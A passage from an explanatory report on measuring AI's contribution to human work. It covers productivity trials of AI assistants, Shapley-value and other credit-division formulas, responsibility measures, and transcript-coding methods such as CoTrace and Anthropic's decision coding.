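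The researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among people who have received a tool with the change over the same period among those who haven't. If agents with the assistant go from 2.0 to 2.4 resolved issues an hour while the others go from 2.0 to 2.1, the estimated effect is 0.3 issues an hour. The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant.

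On average, the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15%. Less experienced and less skilled agents became faster and gave better help. The most experienced and skilled agents became a little faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. So the same tool can help a team of novices a lot and a team of experts hardly at all. This fits METR's first trial, although the jobs and models were very different.

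In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three trials that randomly assigned access to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, by worker or by team. The version they studied, from 2022 and 2023, mostly completed code as people typed. Their main outcome was the number of pull requests, which are packages of code changes that developers submit for colleagues to review.

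| Company | Trial period | Developers | Change in pull requests for adopters | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022–Apr 2023 | 1,746 | +27% | 13 |
| Accenture | Jul–Dec 2023 | 320 | +18% | 19 |
| Unnamed electronics maker | Sept–Oct 2023 | 3,054 | +54% | 43 |
| Combined | | | +26% | 10 |

The combined estimate has a 95% interval from roughly 6% to 46%, so the effect is fairly clearly positive, but its size is uncertain. A second trial at Accenture, which the company abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants, suggested a fall in pull requests, but with a very large margin of error. Including it lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

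These trials also show how much random assignment can matter. Ignoring the random assignment and comparing changes among developers who adopted Copilot with changes among those who hadn't gave an effect of 8% at Microsoft and 53% at Accenture. These figures differ from the randomised estimates in the table partly because of noise and partly because the two methods average over different people. But the comparison gave a lower estimate than the randomised one at Microsoft and a much higher one at Accenture, so there is no simple rule for correcting studies that lack random assignment.

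Microsoft had trouble keeping its control group, as METR would later. It ended its trial early, in April 2023, because people without Copilot had heard about coding assistants and were asking for access. Uptake was also slow among the developers offered Copilot. Only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks, and it took two reminder emails in February 2023 to raise this to 42.5%.

### Correcting for people who don't use the tool

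When many people ignore an offer of AI, comparing everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't will understate what the tool does for its users. Suppose a firm offers a tool to a randomly chosen half of its staff. Average output in that half is 6% higher than in the other half, and use of the tool is 40 percentage points higher. If the offer changed nothing for people whose use stayed the same, the 40% whose use changed must account for the whole gain:

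effect on those who took it up = effect of access ÷ increase in use = 6% ÷ 0.40 = 15%.

Economists call the 6% an intention-to-treat effect and the 15% a local average treatment effect. The figures in the table are local average treatment effects.

The division is valid only if the offer is made at random, doesn't put anyone off using the tool, and affects output only through use of the tool. If the offer came with a training course that would have raised everyone's output by 2% even without the tool, the tool accounts for only 4%, and the estimate falls to 10%. The division also assumes that people's output doesn't depend on whether their colleagues have the tool. If users help teammates in the control group, the 6% is too low, and dividing by 0.40 magnifies the error.

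Even if all of this holds, the 15% gain applies only to people whose use depended on the offer. If 55% of workers with the offer used the tool and 15% of workers without the offer did, the estimate leaves out the 15% who would have used it anyway and the 45% who ignored the offer. It may be a poor guide to what would happen if the firm made everyone use the tool. The gain is also a percentage of the average worker's output. If the people whose use depended on the offer would have produced 20% more than average without the tool, the same gain is only 12.5% of their own output.

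*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a six-month trial in which half of 7,137 workers at many firms received an AI tool built into their email, document and meeting software. An earlier version of the paper, with about 6,000 workers, reported that access to the tool reduced email time by 1.4 hours a week on average, and that using it reduced email time by 3 hours. Dividing the first figure by the second implies that access raised use by about 47 percentage points.

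The effect of access is the relevant figure for a manager who pays for every employee's licence, used or not. If the firm pays only for use, the effect on users may be more relevant, as Cui and colleagues point out. Early take-up can also be a poor predictor of later take-up, as Microsoft's reminders show.

Dillon and colleagues found that the tool mainly affected what workers could change by themselves, such as how long they spent on email, and not what required coordination with others. A trial that gives AI to half the staff may therefore miss gains that appear only when a whole firm reorganises its work.

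### Trials from 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them free access for two months. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that after six months, this group had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to finish a paper, so the extra projects may still lead to more papers. They may also be projects that were worth starting only because starting had become easier.

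A quarter of the control group used AI to clean data, compared with 34% of those given free access to Claude Code. Dividing the 14% effect by that 9-point difference, to correct for the control group's AI use, would give an absurd effect of over 150%. The correction fails because Claude Code could lead to new projects in many other ways, and because people who already used a chatbot for data cleaning could switch to a better tool without changing the 34%. The trial measures the gain from free Claude Code over whatever AI people were already using.

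*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that Microsoft engineers who took up coding agents in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. The comparison was not randomised, and the baseline again included AI, since the engineers had already had other versions of Copilot for years. According to the paper, some randomised field experiments on developers found no significant change in merged pull requests, while others found an increase.

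Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI at different times and found that gains in coding only partly carried through to software output. When workers used AI agents, their colleagues took longer to review code and asked for revisions more often. A trial that counts only the code each person submits would record the gain but could miss the extra work for reviewers.

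AI can also speed up work while lowering its quality. In *Faster, Higher, Stronger?*, Klier (2026) gave 128 employees of an industrial firm three typical office tasks, with or without AI. Those with AI were faster on all three. Their work was better when they had to package existing knowledge or create something new, but worse when they had to find information.

AI matters more to some workers because it lets them do tasks they otherwise could not. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) gave AI to a random selection of 673 German apprentices in information technology. On tasks beyond their training, those with AI did better by 26 to 31 percentage points. A task-randomised trial in which workers pick their own tasks could easily miss this benefit, because few people would list a task they can't do.

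Trials that randomise workers for long enough can also measure what people learn. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* describes a three-month trial with patent attorneys in which AI improved the quality of work at every level of seniority. After 90 days, senior lawyers who had used AI also showed better judgement than those who had not. Junior lawyers showed no average gain in skill, but their scores spread out, with more at both the high and low ends. If people's skills change during a trial, so does the baseline of what they could do without AI.

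These studies are hard to combine because there are so many outcomes they could measure. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed research on coding assistants and counted 187 measures of productivity or something related to it. A typical study used five. They conclude that AI can help developers, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer across settings.

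### Uplift without a share of credit

The 15% gain in customer support is a percentage of what agents did without the assistant. If they resolved 100 issues without it and 115 with it, they would resolve 15 fewer issues if they lost it, a drop of 13%. That 13% is the AI's marginal contribution to the total, but neither percentage measures its share of the credit.

Dividing the credit also requires knowing how many issues the AI could resolve alone, and the study had no AI-alone arm. Weitze's method gives each partner its solo result plus some part of the interaction. With the same 15% uplift, the AI's share of the credit could be from 0% to 13% if it could resolve no issues alone, or from 13% to 52% if it could resolve 60.

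Uplift also doesn't measure who produced the work. In METR's first trial, AI slowed developers down, so its uplift was negative, but they still kept some of the code it wrote.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the larger gains of less skilled customer support agents to AI suggestions that drew on data from highly productive agents. Novices therefore benefited partly from their colleagues' know-how, but a comparison of agents with and without the assistant includes that benefit in the measured effect of AI.

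## Dividing a joint result with the Shapley value and other formulas

Weitze's method gives a range of 50% to 75% for the AI's share of the credit for the analyst's report. Someone who needs a single figure, perhaps to split a bonus, needs a rule for choosing one point in that range. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing what a group has earned together. It averages each partner's marginal contribution over every order in which the partners could have joined.

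With two partners there are only two orders. The AI raises the report's score from 0 to 60 if it joins first, and from 40 to 80 if it joins second, so its credit is the average of 60 and 40, or 50 points. The analyst adds 40 points by joining first and 20 by joining second, which averages to 30. The credits add up to the report's 80 points, and the AI's share is 62.5%. For any person and AI,

AI's credit = ½ × (AI alone − neither) + ½ × (both − person alone).

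With n partners, the credit of partner i is

Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Here v is the score a group achieves, S is a group of |S| partners that doesn't include i, and the sum runs over every such group. The fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The formula needs a score for every possible group, so two partners require 4 scores and ten require 1,024. The textbook chapter *Cooperative Games* describes a common shortcut for large groups, which is to average over a random sample of joining orders.

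### Where the equal split comes from

Shapley derived his formula as the only one that meets four conditions, which *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) sets out in simple form. The credits must add up to the joint score (efficiency). Two partners who would add the same amount to every group must get the same credit (symmetry). A partner who never adds anything must get no credit (the null-player condition). The credit for two jobs taken together must equal the sum of the credits for each (additivity).

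For two partners, additivity lets us treat the report as three jobs: one worth 60 points that depends only on the AI, one worth 40 that depends only on the analyst, and one worth −20 that exists only when both take part. By the null-player condition and efficiency, the AI gets all 60 points from the first job and the analyst gets all 40 from the second. The partners are interchangeable in the third job, so by symmetry each gets −10. The AI's total is therefore 50 and the analyst's is 30.

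So the Shapley value always gives each partner its solo result plus half the interaction. The half is a convention that comes from the symmetry condition, which takes no account of who worked harder, who had the idea or who could have done more. Without symmetry, other rules become possible, including chronological credit, which credits each partner with what it added when it joined. *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) points out that this rule still meets the other three conditions. If the analyst writes a draft and the AI improves it, each gets 40 points. If the AI writes the draft and the analyst improves it, the AI gets 60 and the analyst 20. These are the two ends of Weitze's range, and the Shapley value is the midpoint.

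### An AI and a colleague at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that provides the scores this calculation needs, although the partners are an AI and a human colleague. In 2024, 791 professionals at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day on real problems from their own business units, such as coming up with new products or packaging. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without a tool that ran on GPT-4. Each pair had one commercial specialist and one from research and development. Experts who didn't know who had used AI rated the 550 proposals from 1 to 10. The table shows each group's average quality, in standard deviations above the average for employees working alone without AI.

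| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| One employee | 0 | 0.373 |
| Two employees | 0.245 | 0.392 |

Treating one employee without AI as the starting point, the credits are

AI: ½ × 0.373 + ½ × (0.392 − 0.245) = 0.260

colleague: ½ × 0.245 + ½ × (0.392 − 0.373) = 0.132.

The AI therefore gets 66% of the improvement and the colleague 34%. The interaction is −0.226, which suggests that the AI and the colleague could partly replace each other.

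These figures are much less certain than they look. With two partners, the gap between their Shapley values always equals the gap between what each adds alone, here 0.128. If we treat the four groups as independent, the published standard errors imply that the 95% interval for that gap is roughly −0.09 to 0.35, so the colleague may deserve as much credit as the AI. The sign of the interaction is also uncertain. When Dell'Acqua and colleagues adjust for differences between participants, such as seniority and experience, the AI's share falls to 57%.

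The choice of outcome matters more. A company looking for new products may care mainly about its best ideas, and the researchers also report how often proposals ranked in the top 10%. The rate was 5.8% for one employee alone, 9.5% for two, 7.7% for one with AI and 15.0% for two with AI. The same formula gives the AI 40% of the improvement and the colleague 60%, although these differences are noisy too.

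A single credit figure can also combine a gain with a loss. Participants wrote five ideas and then chose one to develop. AI raised the average quality of the ideas, but participants with AI chose their best idea about 37% of the time, compared with about half the time for pairs without AI.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest a different split. AI improved the work of single employees by 0.37 and the work of pairs by 0.15. They therefore attribute roughly 40% of the single employees' gain to help that pairs also benefit from, and the other 60% to AI replacing what a colleague would have provided. They call this split indicative rather than causal. The percentages divide the AI's effect between two explanations and are not shares of credit for the AI or a person.

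### What happens with no partners

The AI's 66% is a share of the improvement over one employee's work, not of the whole proposal. To divide credit for the whole proposal, we also have to count the first employee as a partner and set a value for the case where nobody takes part.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that an employee's proposal improved in quality by about 6.3% with a colleague, 9.6% with AI and 10.2% with both. Suppose one employee's proposal is worth 100, no proposal is worth 0, and either employee would do equally well alone. If the AI can't produce a proposal without a person, its Shapley value is 4.5 of the 110.2 that two employees and the AI produce together, or 4%. If it could produce a proposal worth 100 by itself, its share would be 34%. The experiment had no AI-alone group, so it can't show which assumption is closer to the truth. Many participants with AI took more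 than three quarters of their final sentences from it, so the AI's production share in their proposals, counted by sentences, was higher than either figure.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes that researchers usually set the value of the empty group to zero but sometimes use a fixed baseline. This choice can greatly change how credit is divided. In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73% and the pair 69%. If the empty group's value is zero, the AI gets 43.5 of the 69 points, or 63%. If it is 50, the score expected from tossing a coin, the pair's improvement is 19 points, of which the person gets 0.5 and the AI gets 18.5, or 97%.

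The AI-alone score can be just as hard to determine. *From Formulation to Articulation* describes a human who reduces a theorem to a simpler problem. An AI then proves a lemma that lets the human finish the proof. The AI could not have proved the lemma before the human stated the simpler problem. If an AI can do nothing until a person acts, its solo score is zero, and the Shapley formula gives it half the uplift. In the analyst's report, the AI's share of the 80 points would then be 20 instead of 50.

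An evaluator could instead give the AI a written brief, but the AI's solo score would then include the work of whoever wrote the brief, as with the medical scenarios in Bean and colleagues' experiment.

### Who counts as a partner

Sempere's *Shapley values* shows that regrouping the partners can change a charity's credit even when its work stays the same. In an invented example, an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. If the state counts as one partner, the charity gets credit for half of the extra vaccinations, or 250,000. If the state counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity gets an eleventh, or about 45,000.

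The same thing happens with an AI product that consists of a model and a prompt template, neither of which works without the other. If the analyst and the product are useless alone and worth 80 points together, the analyst gets 40. Counting the model and the template separately cuts this to 26.7. In the original example, where the analyst and the AI can partly replace each other, the same split raises the analyst's credit from 30 to 33.3.

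Counting unused alternatives as partners can also change how credit is divided. Suppose the firm also subscribes to a second AI that could do exactly what the first does. The report's score is 80 whether or not anyone uses the second AI, but counting it as a partner lowers the analyst's credit from 30 points to 26.7. A search engine that could supply some of the same facts would raise the same problem.

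The list of partners can also include the people whose work trained the AI, even if they never saw the report. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) treats the owners of training data as the partners and proposes paying them according to how much their data raises the chance that a model would generate a given work. *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (2024) divides the reward for an image between artists and the generative model. A percentage reported for "the AI" is therefore ambiguous unless readers know whether it includes credit for the people whose work trained it.

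### Points or logarithms

People often describe productivity gains as percentages, which combine naturally on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a blank template would score 1 point of satisfaction with the analyst's client instead of 0. The AI then gets 63% of the improvement measured in points, but 55% measured in logarithms. As the template's score approaches zero, the logarithmic split approaches 50:50, because the first partner's step up from almost nothing outweighs whatever the second partner adds. At exactly zero, the logarithm is undefined.

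Changing the scale can change the sign of the interaction. At Procter & Gamble, proposals averaged about 381 words for one employee alone, 412 for two, 886 for one with AI and 925 for two with AI. Measured in words, the interaction is positive, because the AI and the colleague together added 544 words, slightly more than the 535 predicted by adding their separate effects. On a logarithmic scale it is negative, because multiplying the separate effects predicts proposals 2.51 times as long as one employee's, but they were 2.43 times as long. The AI's share of the extra length is about 93% or 94% on either scale because the colleague added so little, but the choice of scale matters more when both partners have large effects.

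### When the AI improves

A person's share can fall even if their work stays the same. Suppose a new model scores 70 alone instead of 60, while the analyst still scores 40 alone and the pair scores 80. The analyst's credit falls from 30 points to 25. If the new model also raises the joint score to 90, the analyst keeps 30 points but their share falls from 37.5% to 33%, although removing them would still lower the joint score by 20 points. If the model scores 80 alone and the pair also scores 80, the analyst adds nothing to the finished report but still gets 20 points, because the analyst comes first in one of the two orders.

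Something similar happens in systems made only of AI agents. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) calculated the Shapley values of language models of different sizes that compete for tasks. Adding a memory to the system consistently lowered the largest model's value and generally raised those of the smaller models. A firm that set pay by Shapley shares could end up cutting its analysts' share after every model release.

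### Rival formulas

The simplest alternative is last-in credit, which gives each partner its marginal contribution to the finished team, or 40 points for the AI and 20 for the analyst. It needs only one comparison per partner. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses it to approximate the Shapley value when training teams of AI agents, by removing an agent from a recorded run and measuring how much the reward drops. The approximation fails badly when partners duplicate each other. If two AI attempts at a problem follow the same reasoning, removing either one does not lower the reward, so both get zero credit. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) uses the Shapley value because it divides the credit equally between them.

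The Banzhaf value averages a partner's marginal contribution over every group it could join, giving each group equal weight. With two partners, it is identical to the Shapley value. With more partners, the credits may not add up to the joint score. If three partners are all necessary for 80 points, each makes a difference to only one of the four groups it could join and gets 20. The credits total 60, whereas the Shapley value divides the full 80 points equally, giving each partner about 26.7. The Banzhaf value can still rank partners, but someone using it to divide a bonus pool would have to rescale the credits.

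Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure responsibility for an outcome that either happens or doesn't. A partner's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that partner. If no changes could make the outcome depend on that partner, the degree of responsibility is zero. When a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so each supporter's responsibility is 1. When the candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other votes would have to change first, so each supporter's responsibility is 1/6.

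For the analyst's report, this measure depends on the client's pass mark. At 30, either partner would pass alone, so each has a responsibility of ½. At 50, the AI would pass alone but the analyst would not, so the AI has a responsibility of 1 and the analyst 0. At 70, neither would pass alone, so each has a responsibility of 1. These numbers don't add up to a fixed total, so they can't serve as shares of the result. They may be more useful for predicting whom people will hold responsible. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment with a counting game in which the measure predicted participants' judgements more accurately than a simple counterfactual did.

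Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, reject this approach for people working with machines. It looks back at one known set of actions, whereas designers need to know what a person will contribute on average over future cases. Their own measure asks how much of the final action remains unpredictable once we know what the machine did:

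human responsibility = entropy of the action given the machine's output ÷ entropy of the action.

Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible action, and it equals 1 when there are two equally likely actions. Suppose a machine labels half of all scans suspicious, and the doctor who makes the final decision agrees with it 90% of the time, whichever label it gives. The doctor's responsibility is then 0.47, and it falls to 0.08 if they agree 99% of the time. Douer and Meyer use calculations like this to argue that putting a human "in the loop" of an autonomous weapon may give that person little real influence.

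*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model in two laboratory experiments, where people classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The model's predictions correlated strongly with both the participants' measured influence and their ratings of their responsibility. The exception was people who were poor at the task and had a system that was much better at it. They relied on the system less than they should have, and so had more influence than was optimal under the model.

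That exception shows why influence is a poor measure of credit. A doctor who ignores the machine and tosses a coin has a responsibility of 1, while one who studies every scan and always reaches the machine's verdict has a responsibility of 0, even if they would have caught its mistakes. Guo and colleagues' method is better suited to measuring the value of a judgement because it can estimate what human decisions add to the AI's predictions and what the predictions add to the decisions. Both methods work best for repeated decisions with a fixed set of options, and would be hard to apply to a market report.

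### Few real applications

No published trial seems to have used the Shapley value to divide credit between a worker and an AI assistant. Three-arm experiments already provide the necessary scores, except for the empty case, but researchers usually run them to study uplift or synergy. Riedl and Weidmann, for example, estimated abilities rather than shares of credit. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) applies the Shapley value to decisions people make with AI, but it divides the value among pieces of information, not between the person and the AI.

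Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, come closest. They propose a system for paying everyone who contributes to an AI-generated image, including the people who build and prompt the models. In one test, a person had merged three image models to produce a picture. The partners were the three models and "builder effort", human work such as tuning settings, designing the merge and selecting the best results. They scored each group of partners by how closely its images resembled the final picture.

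The ordinary Shapley value gave human effort 63% of the credit at this stage, close to the 62% average from 100 volunteers. This match is encouraging, but it comes from a single picture, and resemblance to the final picture is not the same as quality. Shi and colleagues also had to set some scores by rule, such as zero for human effort without a model. Their adjusted formula matched the volunteers more closely overall, but they had used human ratings to choose its settings.

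Other applications leave out either the human or the AI. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides credit among three AI agents that answer separate parts of medical questions. Its main comparison with the Shapley value removes the hard part of the problem by deliberately excluding interaction between the agents. *Intelligent Machines and Incomplete Information* (2024) uses the two-partner formula in a theoretical model of two employees' pay, and interprets each employee's solo result as their performance during a probation period. An employer could put an AI through a similar probation, but the employer would still have to decide who writes the prompts.

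### The case for and against

The main argument for the Shapley value is that it avoids counting the same benefit twice. Sempere imagines that Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give to charity. If both give to a project that needs $2,000, it produces 15 units of good. If each funds a separate $1,000 project, each project produces 10. With the shared project, each donor can claim all 15 units, because none would exist without their gift. Two donors who each want to maximise their impact counted this way will therefore choose the shared project, even though separate projects would produce 20 units in total. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the shared project and 10 each for separate ones, so donors who maximise Shapley value will fund the separate projects.

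Last-in credit can also be too low. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time, so the world would have lost little if one of them had never lived. Sempere finds it absurd to conclude that neither deserves any credit, and the Shapley value gives each of them half. By the same reasoning, an analyst would get some credit for a report that an AI could have written equally well.

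But Sempere's donors choose well only if both follow the rule. Suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to the shared project and can't get it back. If Alice joins him, the world gains 15 units. If she funds a separate project, it gains 10, because Bob's money is wasted. Her Shapley value is still 7.5 for joining and 10 for going elsewhere, so choosing the option with the higher value would lead to the worse result. Comparing what would happen with and without her $1,000 would lead her to join Bob.

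A firm deciding whether to keep an AI is usually in Alice's position, since it already has an analyst. If the firm cancelled its subscription, it would lose 40 points. The AI's Shapley value of 50 differs from that loss because it averages what the AI adds to the analyst's work with what the AI would add if there were no analyst.

Shapley credit can also reward people for choosing a worse way of working. Suppose an analyst can either write a report worth 10 points alone or submit an AI's report worth 100 points unchanged. The Shapley value gives the analyst 10 points for the first report and nothing for the second, so an analyst who wants credit has reason to write the worse report. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that every rule meeting the efficiency, null-player and additivity conditions can create this incentive, however large the gap in quality. One rule that avoids this incentive divides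 the value of the finished work equally among every person or AI that could have contributed by any available route. The analyst would then get 5 points for writing the worse report and 50 for submitting the better one, even though the AI did all the work on it.

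## Coding transcripts for who contributed what

The Shapley value needs scores for work that usually doesn't exist, such as the report the AI would have written alone. Transcript coding instead uses a record of the session, which many AI tools save. People or a language model label the parts of the record by who contributed them. The labels give a production share that can count ideas and choices instead of words.

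Coders first choose a unit to count, such as a turn (one message), a requirement or a decision. Suppose the AI offers the analyst five angles for the market report and the analyst picks the third. Each partner has contributed one turn, but the exchange contains only one decision, and coders need a rule for crediting it. They write such rules beforehand, with examples, in a codebook. The rule might credit whoever proposed the chosen angle, whoever picked it, or both, so two careful teams using different rules can get opposite results from the same log.

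At least two coders then label the same material separately and compare their labels. Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other, because coders would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two coders label 100 decisions, and each credits 80 to the human and 20 to the AI. They agree on 80 of the decisions, 70 credited to the human and 10 to the AI, so raw agreement is 80%. Two coders who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If the second coder had credited all 100 decisions to the human, raw agreement would still be 80%, but kappa would be 0.

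Both coders in the example attribute 20% of the decisions to the AI, but they agree on only half of those decisions. Matching totals can therefore hide a lot of disagreement. Even a high kappa only means that the coders apply the codebook in the same way, which they could do with a bad codebook.

### Tracing requirements with CoTrace

Hand-coding long sessions is slow, so researchers increasingly give the job to language models. Kim and colleagues do this in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* with a method called CoTrace. Its unit is the requirement, the smallest condition on the output that someone can check with a yes or no. In a plan for a day in New York, one requirement might be a rest stop after lunch. CoTrace works in four steps:

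1. A model splits each message into actions, such as asking, suggesting or supplying code, and links them to the outcomes the pair is working towards. It labels each action as shaping the goal, executing it, or neither.
2. For each outcome, a model lists the requirements that someone stated as binding, and records which actions created, revised or deleted them.
3. A filter keeps the earlier turns whose meaning is close to that of the turn where the requirement appeared. A model then judges whether each action in those turns influenced the requirement directly, influenced it indirectly by providing context, or had no effect. Indirect influence scores 1 to 3 and direct influence 4 or 5.
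4. A program adds up the scores for each partner and each role.

Suppose the AI asks whether the market report should cover competitors, and the analyst replies that it must include a table of five rivals' prices. The analyst's reply scores 5 because it created the requirement. If the model gives the AI's question an indirect score of 2, the AI's share of the shaping is 2/7, or 29%.

Now suppose the AI never asked, but delivered a draft without any prices, and the analyst noticed the gap. Writing a draft is an executing action, so the draft's influence counts toward the AI's execution score, and the AI's share of the shaping is zero. This scoring may miss much of the AI's influence. When the researchers sorted 30 user-created requirements by hand, they traced 18 to a draft, a plan or other material from the AI.

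Kim and colleagues applied CoTrace to 638 public conversations with commercial chatbots, covering programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The models accounted for 11% to 26% of goal-shaping, depending on the task, and for 96% to 99% of execution. They rarely set the overall goal but contributed more to the details, such as technical constraints and correctness checks. In data analysis, they created 47% of the individual requirements. A conference version of *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* reports that they contributed about 10% of goal-shaping "at the macro level". All these figures describe the same chats, so anyone quoting one should say which level it refers to.

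The comparison with AI agents is harder to interpret. In logs from a system where the AI could act by itself, it created only 5% to 18% of the requirements, compared with 33% to 47% in ordinary chats on similar tasks. The researchers conclude that agents take less initiative in shaping goals. But CoTrace counts only requirements that someone states, so it misses choices an agent makes silently, such as which statistical test to use. In a simulation where language models played both partners, making the agent send a message before every action raised its share of requirements from 24.5% to 42.9%. Some of that increase may be real, since a partner can respond to an announced plan, but some may come from the agent announcing choices it would have made anyway.

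The user's style matters at least as much. When the researchers told the simulated user to be vague, the assistant's share of requirements rose from 31% to 70%. The number of requirements created in a session had essentially no correlation with the quality of the output.

### Can a model do the coding?

To check CoTrace, one of the researchers reviewed samples of its goals, requirements and influence labels, and accepted between 92% and 97% of them. These are accuracy figures rather than kappas, and they are probably too high, because someone who sees the model's answer first may be inclined to accept it, and a requirement that the model missed can't lower the score.

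A tougher check is to replace the main judge, GPT-5.2. Kim and colleagues matched its requirements with those from other models and measured how far the models linked the same actions to each requirement. They divided the number of actions both models linked by the number either linked, so if one links actions 1 to 4 and the other links actions 2 to 5, the overlap is three out of five, or 60%. Overlap with GPT-5.2 averaged 70% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet but only 28% for the small Llama-3.1-8B. Llama traced 77% of requirements to the assistant's messages, against 37% for GPT-5.2, so the choice of judge can double the AI's apparent part in creating requirements. A model as weak as Llama is a poor choice of judge anyway, though. When Claude received GPT-5.2's requirements and only had to label influence, the two models' scores for users' shaping correlated at 0.84.

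The researchers also corrupted up to 30% of the labels at random, which changed the AI's share of shaping by less than one percentage point. This suggests that random errors have little effect on the estimate, but biased errors don't cancel out. Only nine of the 184 influence labels checked by hand were wrong, but six of those credited the wrong partner. In some, the user had given a broad goal and the AI had worked out the specific requirements, but the judge credited the user. If the judge often credits users for the AI's work elsewhere, the estimate of 11% to 26% is too low.

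### What people made of the analysis

Kim and colleagues also showed CoTrace's results to ten people who had just planned a trip with a language model. The participants rated each partner's contribution on a 5-point scale before and after seeing the results. On average, they rated their own part in the execution 1.8 points lower afterward and the AI's part 0.5 points higher.

The shift of nearly 2 points was in ratings of who carried out the work. Average ratings of goal-shaping, which CoTrace was built to measure, hardly changed, rising 0.2 points for the participants themselves and falling 0.4 for the AI. Individual ratings of the AI's goal-shaping changed by 1.6 points on average, but some rose and others fell.

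The researchers take the shift as a sign that people misjudge their own AI-assisted work. They may be right, and nine of the ten participants said the tool had made them notice something new. But the researchers acknowledge that participants may just have moved towards the numbers on the screen. Showing some participants a deliberately wrong analysis would help separate the two explanations. The log held one participant's options and choice, but not the thinking in between. The tool had credited this participant with no execution, and they objected: "I guess it doesn't see the cognitive work of choosing between the items."

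In a smaller test, two graduate students acted as teaching assistants and used CoTrace to review two students' logs from a course. They revised their estimates of how much the students had relied on AI in three of the four cases. They still disagreed about what to do with this information. One teaching assistant gave one of the students a mark of 0, while the other kept that student's original mark of 100.

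### Counting decisions, or whole conversations

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) assigns credit decision by decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model lists the meaningful decisions in each session, classifies each as planning (what to do, what counts as finished) or execution (which files to change, what code to write), and credits it to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

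Combining these into one figure requires deciding how much a planning decision is worth. In a session with 5 planning and 20 execution decisions split in those proportions, the user makes 7.5 of the 25 decisions, or 30%. If planning and execution each count for half of the total, the user's share is 45%.

The study also suggests that a large AI share need not mean the user was passive. A typical prompt led to about five actions by Claude and 600 words of output when the model rated the user a novice, and about twelve actions and 3,200 words when it rated the user an expert. Expert users thus got more out of each prompt, which lowered their own share of the words.

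These labels are hard to check. More than 90% of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or modifying code had recorded code changes, but those records can't be used to confirm who made a decision. Anthropic notes that the sessions may also be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth.

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts whole conversations into two coarser categories: automation, where the person hands over a task, and augmentation, where the person and Claude work on it together. Anthropic (2026) extended the series with new measures of conversations from November 2025. These categories help track habits across an economy, but they don't measure contribution. If the analyst writes two pages of exact instructions and accepts the first draft, the conversation looks like automation, even though the analyst shaped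 nearly everything in it.

### How much of its research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic applied this kind of coding to its own AI research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how much of their research AI performs, and gives Anthropic's own figures. The measure uses a scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), in which the research group Epoch AI listed over sixty AI research tasks and rated how far AI had automated each.

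| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | The AI adds nothing |
| 1 | Marginal | The AI is handy for lookups, brainstorming or polishing |
| 2 | Assists | The AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person drives and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | The AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the calls and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | The AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
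| 5 | Autonomous | The AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

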